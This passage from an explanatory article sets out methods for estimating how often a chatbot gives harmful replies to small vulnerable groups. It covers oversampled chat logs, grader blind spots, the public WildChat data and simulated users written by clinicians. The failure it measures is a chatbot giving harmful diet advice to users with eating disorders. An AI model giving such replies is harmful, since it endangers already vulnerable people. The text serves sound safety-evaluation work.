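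Oversampling the group gives a better estimate. The developer could search ten million past messages, find about 1,000 from the group, and expect 100 bad replies among them. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling this way for rare failures, with a correction to the overall rate, but leave it to future work. Searching chat logs for signs of illness would also raise privacy problems.

Graders can miss a failure even when the sample contains many cases of it. Suppose the example company has conversations from an older version of its chatbot, with ten messages per session, and harmful diet advice appears once in 10% of the group's sessions. That is 1% of the group's messages and, if the group sends 2% of all messages, 0.02% of the total. A sample of 700,000 messages would contain about 140 cases, far above the threshold. But a grader would pass most of them as ordinary diet advice unless the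 user had mentioned the eating disorder earlier in the conversation.

### Who is missing from the replays

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. People may well use temporary chats for the subjects they are most ashamed of, in which case the sample has too few conversations about suicide or eating disorders. The sample also leaves out people who gave up on the product or have not started using it.

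Researchers outside the company can replay public conversations instead. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to make public in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The forecasts were surprisingly good for such old data. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, they were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.

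WildChat is much less suitable for finding failures that affect small groups. A failure that occurs in 0.001% of conversations has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 of them. About two thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, so they can't show harm that builds up slowly. Sheahan and Carroll also note that people who agree to publish their chats may avoid sensitive subjects. A public collection of conversations from consenting members of one group would be more useful to outside researchers than another 100,000 random conversations.

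### Matching the substitute to the question

| Substitute | Can replace group members for | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Finding out whether a chatbot can fail in a known situation, and whether a fix works there | How often real members meet the failure |
| Experts | Choosing situations to test and deciding which answers are dangerous | How members write at home and how an answer affects them |
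| Replayed conversations | Estimating failure rates for existing users whom the developer can identify | How members react to the new answers, or what happens to people outside the data |

For people who are acutely ill with an eating disorder, the example company needs simulated users, experts and replayed conversations. Clinicians can write user profiles from cases they have treated, and past conversations can supply the wording. The company can then run many profiles a few times each, using more than one model to play the users. A harmful reply to a plausible message is enough reason to fix the chatbot, even if no real person has received it yet.

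A result with no failures is harder to trust, because the simulated users may have been too open or too polite to trigger the failure. The company can check this by simulating people like the 29 testers it did recruit, comparing the failure rates, and asking the testers which simulated messages sound wrong. If the simulated users run into the failure much less often than the testers do, the company should rewrite the profiles before relying on them for people it can't test.
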